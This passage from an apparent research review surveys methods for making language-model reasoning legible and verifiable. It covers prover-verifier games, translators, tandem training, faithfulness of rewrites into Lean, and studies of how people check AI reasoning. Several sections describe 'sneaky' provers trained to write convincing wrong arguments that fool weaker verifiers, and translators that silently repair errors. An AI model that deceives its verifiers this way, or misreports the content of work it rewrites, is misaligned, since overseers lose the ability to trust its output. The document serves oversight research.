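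The researchers also tried a reward designed to put correctness first, as the theorem requires, but training went worse. Under that reward, the helpful and sneaky provers developed styles so different that a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. The researchers suspect the verifier learned to recognise each prover's style instead of checking the mathematics. With the reward in the table, the same kind of classifier did little better than guessing by the last round, so the verifier could no longer rely on such simple cues.

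### The legibility tax and the test with people

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover for correctness alone. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible but still reached the right answer.

The researchers then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions from different models, giving them 45 seconds per solution. They excluded problems for which they had only correct or only wrong solutions, as well as four contractors whose judgments were no better than chance. The final data contained about 16,000 judgments.

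OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions optimised for correctness as when judging less optimised ones. But by the end of the game's training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the original model's, which had learned from human-written mathematics.

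Training the prover to write checkable answers made it less accurate than training it only to be correct. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the prover trained only to be correct. This loss of about 20 points is the legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the helpful prover kept half of the improvement from training for correctness, which implies that the original model was right about 40% of the time.

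The loss in accuracy might be smaller under a better design. The helpful and sneaky provers were one model with different prompts, and the researchers suspect that learning to be sneaky made it less accurate in its helpful role. The model also had to solve the problem and explain the solution in the same text, so it couldn't work in a form that suited it and then write a clearer version.

There is weaker evidence that the sneaky prover's tricks became harder for people to spot. In a pilot study, ten people judged solutions from successive rounds in order, over about a month. Their accuracy fell in later rounds, but fatigue could have contributed.

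### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kim and Lee tried to remove the loss of accuracy that comes from training one model to be both correct and checkable. They first trained a solver only to give correct answers, then froze it. They then trained a second model, the translator, to turn each solution into a form that the verifier could check.

The translator also has two roles. In its faithful role, it must keep the solver's final answer, right or wrong, but can change the rest of the argument. In its sneaky role, it receives the correct answer and writes a convincing argument for a wrong one.

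This needed a different definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues required a correct, accepted solution to every problem, which mixes problem-solving ability with legibility. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the translator's correct answers. A system can therefore be perfectly checkable even if its solver makes mistakes, as long as the verifier rejects the wrong answers.

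They proved that their game reaches equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound. In the theorem, a faithful translation earns a higher reward when it is more convincing, even if the solver was wrong. This does no harm at equilibrium, where the verifier can't be fooled, but before then it would teach the translator to defend the solver's mistakes.

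Kim and Lee therefore used a different reward in training. If the solver was wrong, an above-average score from the verifier counted against the translator. They generated four translations at a time and normalised the scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table gives approximate rewards for four translations that all keep the solver's answer.

| Verifier's normalised score | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
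|---|---|---|
| +1.2 | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| −0.4 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| −1.2 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The theorem requires the reward to rise with the score in both columns, so it doesn't cover this training method. The change of sign also discourages convincing defences of mistakes less than it seems to. When the solver is wrong, the translator does best with a score just above average, and an unconvincing translation still gets −2. With only four translations, no normalised score can exceed about 1.7, so even the most convincing defence of a mistake gets a higher reward than an unconvincing one.

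Kim and Lee tested the method on 1,024 grade-school problems, with Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translator and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Their reproduction of the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the legibility tax almost disappeared. This follows largely from the design, since a translator that copies the answer can't make the system much less accurate. It is less clear whether the translations were easier to check. Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. They did not test the translations with people.

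The 22.3% figure may also overstate the drawback of the ordinary game. The prover in that game had to write its checkable solution immediately, while the translator started from an existing solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the lack of prior reasoning could have been a main cause of the gap. Both models are also old and weak by current standards, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a translator could explain the work of a strong reasoning model.

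### Sharing the reasoning with a weaker model

In tandem training, the weaker model helps to write the solution instead of judging it. Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied this method to competition mathematics in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

The researchers started with two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They trained one copy, the senior, and kept the other, the junior, frozen. The two wrote each solution together. At the start of each new word, a coin flip decided which copy would write it, and both then continued from the same text. A verifier checked only the final answer. The researchers updated the senior with GRPO, using only the words it had written.

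If the senior writes something that the junior can't continue, the pair is more likely to get the answer wrong, and the senior loses its reward. Longer turns would be easier to exploit. For example, if the models switched only at the end of a sentence, the senior could avoid handing over to the junior by writing one very long sentence.

The researchers compared the senior with a model trained by ordinary GRPO. They scored each on how often at least one of four attempts was correct, averaged over four benchmarks. In the shared test, the trained model and the junior took turns writing whole lines.

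| Training method | Score alone | Score when sharing with the junior | Share of solo score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% |
| Tandem | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% |
| GRPO with a strong penalty for departing from the junior | 50.2% | 49.2% | 98.0% |

Tandem training lowered solo accuracy by less than a point, well within the margin of error, and the senior performed almost as well when it shared the work. Penalising the model for departing from the junior's way of writing reduced accuracy much more. In the shared test, though, tandem training scored only 2.3 points higher than ordinary GRPO, about the standard error on each score, so the benefit may be modest.

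Jiao and colleagues also measured legibility by how well the junior could predict the senior's next token. The geometric mean of the probabilities the junior gave these tokens was about 88% with ordinary GRPO and about 89% with tandem training. Training length may explain part of the difference, because the researchers selected the tandem model after 120 steps and the GRPO model after 200. At 120 steps, the GRPO model was slightly more predictable than the tandem model, but it was also less accurate and kept only 95.2% of its score when sharing.

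Ordinary GRPO also increased the models' use of headings, bold labels and horizontal rules, while tandem training increased their use of phrases that connect one step to the next. These phrases may help a partner continue the argument, whereas headings mostly change how it looks.

Continuing an argument is a different task from checking it. The junior might succeed because it can follow the senior's reasoning, but it might also correct the senior's mistakes or solve part of the problem independently. Predictable text can also be wrong. The junior did not have to accept or reject complete solutions in the experiment, so the results don't show whether tandem training reduces false acceptances or false rejections.

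### What does each method guarantee?

| Method | What the second model does | Formal guarantee | Accuracy lost | Evidence of legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game with helpful and sneaky provers (Kirchner and colleagues) | Scores solutions | Completeness and soundness at equilibrium, for a different reward | About 20 points | People with 45 seconds judged the solutions about as well as the original model's |
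| Game with a translator (Kim and Lee) | Scores translations | As above, and the translator keeps the solver's answer | 0.1 points | The sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier |
| Tandem training (Jiao and colleagues) | Writes part of each solution | None | 0.7 points | The junior could continue and predict the reasoning |
| Added reward for sufficiency (Yu and colleagues) | Infers the answer from the reasoning | None | Little or none | A strong model could infer the answer without the question |

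Only the games train a verifier on deliberate attempts to fool it, so they address false acceptances most directly. However, their formal guarantees have limited practical value, because neural networks reach an equilibrium only approximately, if at all, and neither of the experiments on written mathematics used the training reward that its theorem covers.

The best evidence of soundness is therefore how well a verifier resists new attacks. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers against verifiers from each round. After the first round, verifiers with about a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted every attack for 8,000 training steps. Verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks until four rounds later. The attacks covered only a few strategies, so a different strategy might still have worked.

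Even perfect completeness and soundness wouldn't ensure that anyone could follow the reasoning. In both theorems for written mathematics, a solution counts as correct if its final answer is correct. A verifier that could solve every problem itself would be perfectly complete and sound without reading the reasoning. The reasoning has to be informative only when the verifier is too weak to find the answer alone.

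The methods also have different practical requirements. The games need problems with known answers and several rounds of training, and the translator adds a second writing stage whenever someone uses the system. Tandem training also needs known answers, but uses the junior only during training. Jiao and colleagues' run took 9.4 hours to reach the selected model, compared with 7.8 hours for ordinary GRPO.

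A game is the better-supported choice for a developer who mainly needs to catch errors, because it trains on wrong solutions and has been tested with humans. Tandem training suits systems in which a weaker model has to continue a stronger model's work.

### Does legibility to one verifier carry over to others?

There is some evidence that training a model to write for a weaker verifier also makes its answers easier for people to check. The clearest example is from Kirchner and colleagues, who trained a prover to write for a small verifier. Its answers also became easier for people to check, even though its reward included no human judgments of legibility.

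The game's results depended on the verifier's size. They were similar when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions filled up with repetitive phrases. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poor training settings as the cause, but they suspect that a tiny verifier can't check the work at all, while a large one makes mistakes that a prover of similar size can easily predict.

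Different models also tend to agree on which reasoning is easy to use. When Roytburg and colleagues ranked the 12 reasoning models by transfer utility, the rankings based on Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B had a correlation of 0.90. Rankings based on a somewhat stronger model, OLMo-3-7B, had a correlation of 0.80 or higher with both.

Aggarwal and colleagues found weaker but still substantial agreement among seven receivers about which sender's reasoning was easiest to follow. Mistral-7B was an exception that a developer testing only on mathematics would have missed. It reached the sender's answer 97% of the time on GSM8K but only 33% on the commonsense benchmark, where no other receiver fell below 77%.

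Two verifiers can also agree on which model writes more clearly while one accepts far more wrong solutions than the other. Soundness in particular may not carry over to a new verifier, because a sneaky prover learns to exploit the weaknesses of the verifier it trains against, and the new one may have different weaknesses. Tandem training has a similar limitation, because its main results pair the senior with the junior it trained with, which was also a copy of the senior before training.

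There is less evidence on recent reasoning models. Roytburg and colleagues measured 12 models, all of them open, because commercial services usually provide only summaries of their models' reasoning. The training experiments used a GPT-4-family model, Llama 2 and a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, all much weaker than today's best systems.

The need for legibility may be growing. Jiao and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-6 Astra solved a set of puzzle games while planning in an algebraic shorthand it had invented. A prover-verifier game might discourage such shorthand, but the legibility tax could be large if the shorthand helps the model think. A translator would leave the shorthand unchanged and explain the result afterwards, if it could understand the shorthand.

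A good test would be to train a recent reasoning model against one weak verifier, then give its correct and wrong solutions to several verifiers not used in training. If both false acceptances and false rejections fell for the new verifiers, the model would have learned to write solutions that are easier to check in general. If they fell only for the original verifier, the model would have learned to write for that verifier in particular.

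## What if the rewritten version differs from the original?

A verdict on a rewrite applies to the original only if the rewrite keeps the original's claims, steps and errors. Language models often correct mistakes as they rewrite, which can make a flawed solution pass. This risk remains even when the rewrite is a formal proof in Lean, because Lean checks only the translated proof.

### How a rewrite can mislead a verifier

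The table gives an invented example of each kind of failure. The verifier in these examples is a process verifier, which rejects a solution with faulty reasoning even if the final answer is right.

| What the rewriter does | Original | Rewrite | Error about the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs an error | x + 4 = 10, so x = 5, and 2x = 12. | x + 4 = 10, so x = 6, and 2x = 12. | False acceptance |
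| Drops a needed step | x² = 9, so x is 3 or −3. The problem says x is positive, so x = 3. | x² = 9, so x = 3. | False rejection |
| Introduces a gap | x is positive, so it isn't 0. Dividing x² = 5x by x gives x = 5. | Dividing x² = 5x by x gives x = 5, so x isn't 0. | False rejection |
| Strengthens a claim | n² ≥ n for every positive whole number n. | n² > n for every positive whole number n. | False rejection |
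| Weakens a claim | Every prime is odd. | Every prime above 2 is odd. | False acceptance |
| Replaces the argument | 16/64 = 1/4, because the 6s cancel. | 16/64 = 1/4, because 16 × 4 = 64. | False acceptance |

Some of these changes can also cause the opposite error, depending on whether they make the argument better or worse. If the original shows only that x ≥ 0 and then divides by x, strengthening the claim to x > 0 removes the mistake from the rewrite and leads to a false acceptance of the original. Weakening a correct lemma can leave a later step without support, which leads to a false rejection.

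Four of the six rewrites keep the original's final answer, so a program that compared only final answers would pass them. Comparing final answers is an even weaker test for proofs, because the problem states the conclusion and nearly every attempt ends with it. Kim and Lee's translator almost always kept the solver's answer, but that doesn't show how faithfully it preserved the reasoning.

The audit of a training dataset in *OPV* gives a rough rate of false rejections caused by poor summaries. *OPV* flagged a solution if at least six of eight checks reported an error. Experts examined 50 flagged solutions and found two that were correct but poorly summarised, so the true rate among all flagged solutions could plausibly be from about 1% to 13%. The researchers had reused the existing write-ups to save money, and they took these cases as a reason to summarise the full reasoning again.

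The experts examined only flagged solutions, so they couldn't find write-ups that hid a mistake and passed. Another 19 of the 50 write-ups changed the problem or added a false condition. Some of these may have been unfaithful too, but the audit's categories don't show whether the change began in the reasoning or the write-up.

### Comparing a translation with its source

Pseudo-Formalization, which translates a proof into self-contained modules, includes an optional loop that checks whether the translation changed the proof. Barkallah and colleagues tell the translator to make only the edits that the format requires. In a separate call, a model then compares each module with the original proof, looking for stronger or weaker claims, missing or added arguments, changes of notation, misreadings, and assumptions that apply more or less widely than before. The model is told not to judge whether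 the original is correct, because a faithful copy of a bad step should pass.

If the model finds a discrepancy, the translator receives its earlier version with a list of the problems and writes a new one. It gets three attempts in total. If the third still has discrepancies, the system verifies it anyway, so the loop can't guarantee a faithful translation.

On Hard2Verify, removing this comparison made the results slightly worse but cut the cost by about a quarter. Barkallah and colleagues leave users to decide whether the improvement is worth the extra cost. They skipped the loop when they tested the full-size GPT-5.4 on research papers.

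The calibrator also reads the original and dismisses objections that the translation caused, so it partly duplicates the loop. The small effect therefore doesn't mean that the translations were nearly always faithful. Removing the comparison could do more harm in a system without a calibrator.

### Formal proofs of the wrong statement

Translation into Lean is the extreme case of rewriting for a verifier. The main risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the original, though Lean's kernel also had a bug in 2026 that could have let an invalid proof pass.

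*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One Lean version omits the condition that the set isn't empty, which makes the statement false. Another is trivially true because it only requires that for each point y, the function is at least as large at some point x as at y, and x can be y itself.

The English sentence doesn't mention the condition about empty sets either, because mathematicians take it for granted. A faithful translator sometimes has to add an unstated premise, so banning all additions wouldn't work.

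Definitions in Lean's libraries can also change a claim's meaning. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent translate the claim that a nonempty set of real matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean version looked like a direct translation, but Mathlib, the main Lean library, defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition without containing the identity. One of the three human reviewers still gave this translation 10 out of 10.

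Zhang and colleagues measured how often such errors occur in translations that compile, meaning Lean accepts them as well formed. Their agent, built on GPT-5.2, translated 227 statements from university textbooks, and 198 of the translations compiled. Two LLM judges together rejected 67 of these, and human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 were wrong. At least 27% of the compiled translations therefore misstated the source.

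Giving the agent access to Lean's error messages raised the share of translations that compiled by 49 percentage points on average, but translations that failed the judges' test made up 22 of those points. A model can get rid of an error message by changing what the statement means.

Newer models make far fewer mistakes. Working without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94% and 96% of the statements. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of these translations, but two other AI systems reviewed the rejections and classified only four as translation errors, about 1% of all the translations that compiled. The true rate could be higher, because the review didn't cover translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Opus 5.5 was also one of the reviewers, so it judged some of its own translations, and both translators may have seen the textbooks in training.

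Errors also occur in widely used benchmarks. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that some formal problems in miniF2F were easier than the originals and that another 16 were impossible to prove as stated.

### Translating the argument as well as the statement

If the goal is to establish that a theorem is true, the formal version only has to state the theorem faithfully, because any valid proof will do. It must also follow the steps of the written proof if the goal is to check that particular proof.

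A real example of the difference comes from the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite groups. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, found a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem and used a different argument. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, describes the result as a key theorem that is true but had a wrong proof. The Lean team disclosed the change. If they had made it silently, the formal proof would have seemed to confirm the flawed argument.

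Language models often make such repairs silently. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) changed one number or symbol in a written proof, or deleted the justification for one step. They then had seven models translate the edited proofs into Lean. The table shows how often four of these models restored the original number, symbol or reasoning on miniF2F. It excludes translations in which the edited part was missing or unclear.

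| Model | Changed number | Changed symbol | Deleted justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 95.9% | 91.7% | 78.6% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 89.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |
| ProofFlow | 67.4% | 73.0% | 71.4% |
| ProofBridge | 60.6% | 55.1% | 86.4% |

ProofBridge and ProofFlow are designed to translate proofs, yet they reversed most of the edits. In one case, an edited proof contained the instruction to rewrite 4 as 5², and ProofBridge wrote 4 = 2² instead. A verifier that read only the translations couldn't have found the errors that translation had removed.

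This test may exaggerate the problem. The prompts asked for Lean code that compiles and didn't reward preserving mistakes. A planted error also leaves the rest of the proof intact, so a model can easily work out what belongs there. A real mistake that affects every later step would be harder to repair by accident.

Wording also affected the translations, so presentation can affect the result even when the final check is mechanical. Gui and colleagues paraphrased the unedited proofs in four ways, and the share that Gemini-3.1-Pro translated fully correctly ranged from 17.2% to 22.5% across the originals and the paraphrases.

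*LeanSide* (2026) found a similar tendency to repair errors in students' work. Its system translates undergraduate linear algebra proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 wrong steps (19%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as omitting a transpose so that the dimensions of two matrices didn't match. A faithful translation wouldn't compile, so the system revised it until the mistake was gone, even though it was prompted to preserve the student's meaning.

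Formal checking also caused false rejections. LeanSide marked 15 of 56 fully correct proofs as wrong or incomplete. It sometimes failed to prove a valid step that used an unusual strategy, and it had trouble when students didn't state the dimensions of a new matrix. A failed formal proof is therefore weak evidence that the original is wrong.

### Formalisation can now take days

Barkallah and colleagues wrote in their proposal for Pseudo-Formalization that formalising research mathematics can take months or years of expert effort, even with substantial help from AI. Some very large projects now take days or weeks. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* described how dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. In November, Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) described a team of 1,000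 agents that reproduced a formal proof, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the newer model took 30 hours.

Formalizing the proof of the classification of finite simple groups took 24 days, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The original proof is about 15,000 pages long, and the formal version is about 43 million lines of Lean.

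The cost of formalisation still matters to a developer who wants to check millions of answers. The 11-day Fermat project used about six billion output tokens, which would cost $240,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million. By comparison, one run of Pseudo-Formalization on a competition solution costs about 17 cents. Formalising a short solution should cost far less than formalising Fermat's Last Theorem.

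These projects also had two advantages that new research often lacks. Mathematicians had studied the proofs for decades, and a program could confirm that the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem matched the one already in Mathlib. A new theorem may depend on new definitions, and somebody has to check those as well as the statement.

People are already publishing Lean code faster than they are checking it this way. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends testing AI-generated code before relying on it and notes that nobody had yet done so systematically for this release. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that doing it badly could cause lasting damage.

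The choice between Lean and structured natural language now depends more on what the user wants to know than on how long formalisation takes. Lean is better for establishing that an important theorem is true, provided someone can check the statement. Structured natural language is often better for judging the reasoning in a particular solution. It can express a wrong step without producing a compiler error that the translator then tries to remove, and it can use concepts that formal libraries don't yet contain.

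### Which safeguards are worth the cost?

One safeguard is back-translation, in which a model translates the rewrite back into ordinary language and someone compares the result with the original. In LeanSide, the back-translating model receives only the Lean code and error messages, so it can't copy the student's wording. The student then checks whether each step still has the intended meaning. Back-translation takes extra model calls and some of the student's time, and it can miss differences hidden in definitions. For example, the faulty matrix statement would probably come back as "closed under inverses", just like the original.

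An independent model can instead compare the two versions directly. *FaithSieve* (2026) has a model score several aspects of each Lean statement, including whether it refers to the same objects as the original, whether its implications run in the same direction and whether it is trivial. Each critical score must exceed a threshold, so a high total can't make up for a low score on a reversed implication.

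Two judges don't necessarily provide two independent checks. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-Pro accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so requiring both to agree removed very few. Their combined verdict still matched the human majority on 54 of 59 translations from another system.

False alarms become a bigger problem as translators improve. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of the judge's rejections are justified. If only 1% are unfaithful, 8% of the rejections are justified, and people who review them will spend most of their time on faithful translations.

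When a trusted formal statement exists, Lean can compare the two versions by checking a proof that each implies the other. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs of translations that the judges had accepted and proved 113 of the pairs equivalent. The search for a proof can fail even when two statements are equivalent, so the other 70 pairs remain undecided.

Links from each rewritten step to its source make the two versions easier to compare. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), a checker matches passages of text with passages of Lean code and can mark passages that have no counterpart, exposing omissions and additions. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes permanent tags that connect every Lean declaration to a 7,500-page reference on algebraic geometry. Recording the links should take little extra work if the rewriter does it while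 rewriting, but the links only identify which passages to compare and don't establish whether they agree.

The verifier can also check both versions, which takes at least one more call. Suppose a rewriter repairs 20% of flawed solutions, and the verifier misses 10% of the flaws that remain in the rewrites. Checking only the rewrites would let through 28% of the flawed solutions. If the verifier misses 30% of flaws in the originals, independently of its other mistakes, requiring both versions to pass would reduce this to about 8%. It would also cause more false rejections. If the false rejection rate were 5% on the rewrites and 10% on the originals, the combined rate would be about 15%.

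A developer can avoid many rejections by checking the answer more closely when only one version passes. If only the rewrite passes, the rewriter may have repaired an error. If only the original passes, the rewriter may have dropped a step or introduced a gap. Links between the versions let a reviewer go straight to the disputed step and its source.

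## Do the formats that help automated verifiers also help people?

Some of these formats probably do help people. People and models both tend to miss steps that an argument leaves out, and both benefit from evidence they can check. But people don't always check most accurately in the formats they like best. Researchers have rarely given people and models the same reasoning in several formats, so most comparisons between the two are indirect.

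The comparison matters because automated verifiers often stand in for human checkers. If a developer chooses a format because it reduces a verifier's mistakes, people who later check the same answers may make more mistakes. For example, someone reading a modular proof from start to finish may find its repeated premises tiring. Human mistakes can also enter a verifier's training data. The experts who labelled data for *OPV* read condensed solutions, so any flaw that condensing hid from them would have led to a wrong label.

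### Interactive layouts

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students judged solutions to GSM8K problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats. One was an ordinary chain of thought. The other three presented the same reasoning as highlighted text, as lines of pseudocode or as a graph that linked each result to the quantities it came from. All three also put the problem beside the solution, summarised its quantities, gave each variable its own colour and had buttons for moving through the steps.

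| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive pseudocode | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Each interactive format did significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. The differences in time, and those between the interactive formats, could be due to chance.

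Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, more than any group's average. The verdicts alone therefore can't show whether the layouts made students better at telling right solutions from wrong ones or just more suspicious. The location results are better evidence, because a student can't identify the wrong step through suspicion alone.

The layouts also changed several things at once. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested one of these changes, coloured highlights, separately. The highlights linked facts in a model's answer to the same facts in the question. Sixty-three students each judged ten answers, with or without highlights, and had up to two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong.

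Highlights cut the average time students took to check an answer from 62 to 47 seconds and reduced false rejections from 21% to 16%, but they raised false acceptances from 28% to 45%. Students may have taken a highlighted fact as a sign that the model had used it correctly. The same highlighting had improved models' problem solving by an average of two to three points on most groups of tasks, so a format that helps a model write an answer can still mislead the person checking it.

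Highlights don't always have this effect. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, reports that written reasoning made people rely more on wrong AI suggestions, while highlighting had no notable effect.

### Preferred formats and accurate formats

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six static formats in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, factual and logic problems in each format, and the researchers inserted one error into some of the solutions. In the error-finding task, each of 50 students saw one problem in all six formats, with an error in some of the solutions. The last column covers only the flawed solutions in which a student picked out a particular step.

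| Format | Voted most helpful overall | Correct solutions flagged | Flawed solutions flagged | Right step chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 3 of 24 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 |
| Plain chain of thought | 11 | 2 of 26 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 |
| Chain chosen by majority vote | 0 | 13 of 104 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 5 of 26 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 |
| Series of subproblems | 11 | 5 of 24 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 |
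| Reusable template | 7 | 4 of 23 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that plain chains of thought, which they call the least structured format, best support verification. Students voted the series of subproblems best for locating errors, but that format had the highest false alarm rate, 21% compared with 8% for plain chains. The difference is three responses, and the false alarms include answers of "I cannot determine".

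The students' votes were also more accurate than the headline result suggests. They did locate errors well in the subproblem format, and they voted plain chains best for detecting errors. The mismatch is clearer for their overall favourite, the plan followed by a solution, where students who flagged a flawed solution chose the right step only 12 times out of 21.

Students detected the flaws more than 90% of the time in every format, perhaps because they could compare a flawed version with correct versions of the same solution. A person who sees only one version would probably miss more flaws.

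Preference can be a reasonable guide to accuracy. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, students were most satisfied with the graph, which also had the highest accuracy.

### Length

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's responses to 15 critical-thinking questions. Eight responses were correct and seven were wrong. The researchers then sorted the responses into three groups by length and estimated how often people recognized wrong responses as wrong.

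| Length of wrong response | Judged correctly | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13–42% |
| Medium | 54% | 36–71% |
| Long | 31% | 17–49% |

For correct responses, the estimates ranged from 71% to 81%. The medium length looks best, but the intervals overlap, and there were only seven wrong responses, an average of two or three per group. One unusually easy question could account for much of the difference. The longest response was 150 words, far shorter than a reasoning model's typical chain of thought.

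*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) provides stronger evidence because it deliberately varied the length of explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

### Trust, agreement and tone

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied moral judgments about images. Each of 800 online workers read one chain of thought and its verdict, said whether the reasoning contained an error, and rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system. Some chains were sound, while the researchers had altered others by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

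Agreement and trust were positively correlated (0.82), and both were negatively correlated with error reports (−0.29 for agreement and −0.45 for trust). Noticing an error is a good reason to trust a system less, so these correlations don't show that trust makes people careless.

The researchers also varied the verdict, which gives better evidence about cause and effect. The table shows how often people reported an error when the verdict matched the benchmark's label and when it didn't.

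| Reasoning | Matching verdict | Opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No inserted error | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

The opposite verdict made people report more errors everywhere, including in reasoning with no inserted error. They seem to have become stricter rather than more discerning, although some may have reasonably assumed that reasoning with a bad conclusion must contain a mistake.

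A confident tone had the opposite effect, with people reporting errors in 40.5% of confidently worded chains and 47.0% of neutral ones. Their agreement and trust hardly changed. These averages appear to include chains without errors, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms.

### Why do the results differ?

Much depends on how many of the answers are wrong. A format that makes people suspicious does well when most answers are wrong, and one that makes them trusting does well when most are right. The highlighting experiment shows how large this effect can be. If the students' error rates stayed the same, their overall accuracy would change as follows:

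| Share of answers that are wrong | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 82% |
| 50% | 76% | 70% |
| 90% | 73% | 58% |

The same highlights help in the first row but do serious harm in the last. In the interactive experiment, 90% of the solutions were wrong, so false alarms barely affected the scores. Lim and colleagues measured false alarms separately but had only about 25 correct solutions for most formats.

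Interactivity may explain why structure helped in only one of the studies. The graph let students trace a number back to its source, whereas a plan is more text to read and compare with the solution. Zhou and colleagues also displayed the same reasoning in every format, while Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each, so the solutions could differ in wording and detail.

The tasks also differed. Undergraduates can work through a GSM8K problem themselves, and a good layout makes this easier. A moral question may have no calculation to redo, so the verdict and tone can influence people more.

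Finally, the researchers inserted errors in different places. A wrong calculation in one step gives the reader a specific mistake to find. Friedman and colleagues left the reasoning intact and changed only the conclusion, so readers had to notice that the two disagreed. Some did, but others trusted the sound reasoning and accepted the conclusion. Medium-length responses might not have the same advantage if the error were in the middle of the argument.

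### Where people and models respond alike

Automated verifiers and people both have trouble with missing steps. Park and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons by giving six models the same material as the human participants.

| Inserted error | People who reported an error | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 39% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66% | 50–88% |

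A model judge's performance depended heavily on its instructions. When the researchers asked it only whether the reasoning contained an error, as they had asked people, it found 31% of the missing steps. When they defined the three kinds of error, it found 79%. It flagged 20% of the sound chains in both cases. A prompt aimed at missing premises raised detection to 90% but also raised false alarms to 50%. Nobody tested whether the definitions would help people.

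Modular proofs state missing premises explicitly, so they are a promising format for people too.

People, like models, seem to gain more from new information than from a persuasive explanation. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims using ChatGPT's explanations or retrieved passages. On claims where the explanation was wrong, they were 35% accurate with the explanation, 54% with the passages, and 49% in the baseline condition. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of presenting an AI assistant's fact checks. Showing only the evidence and search results, without the assistant's judgment, helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

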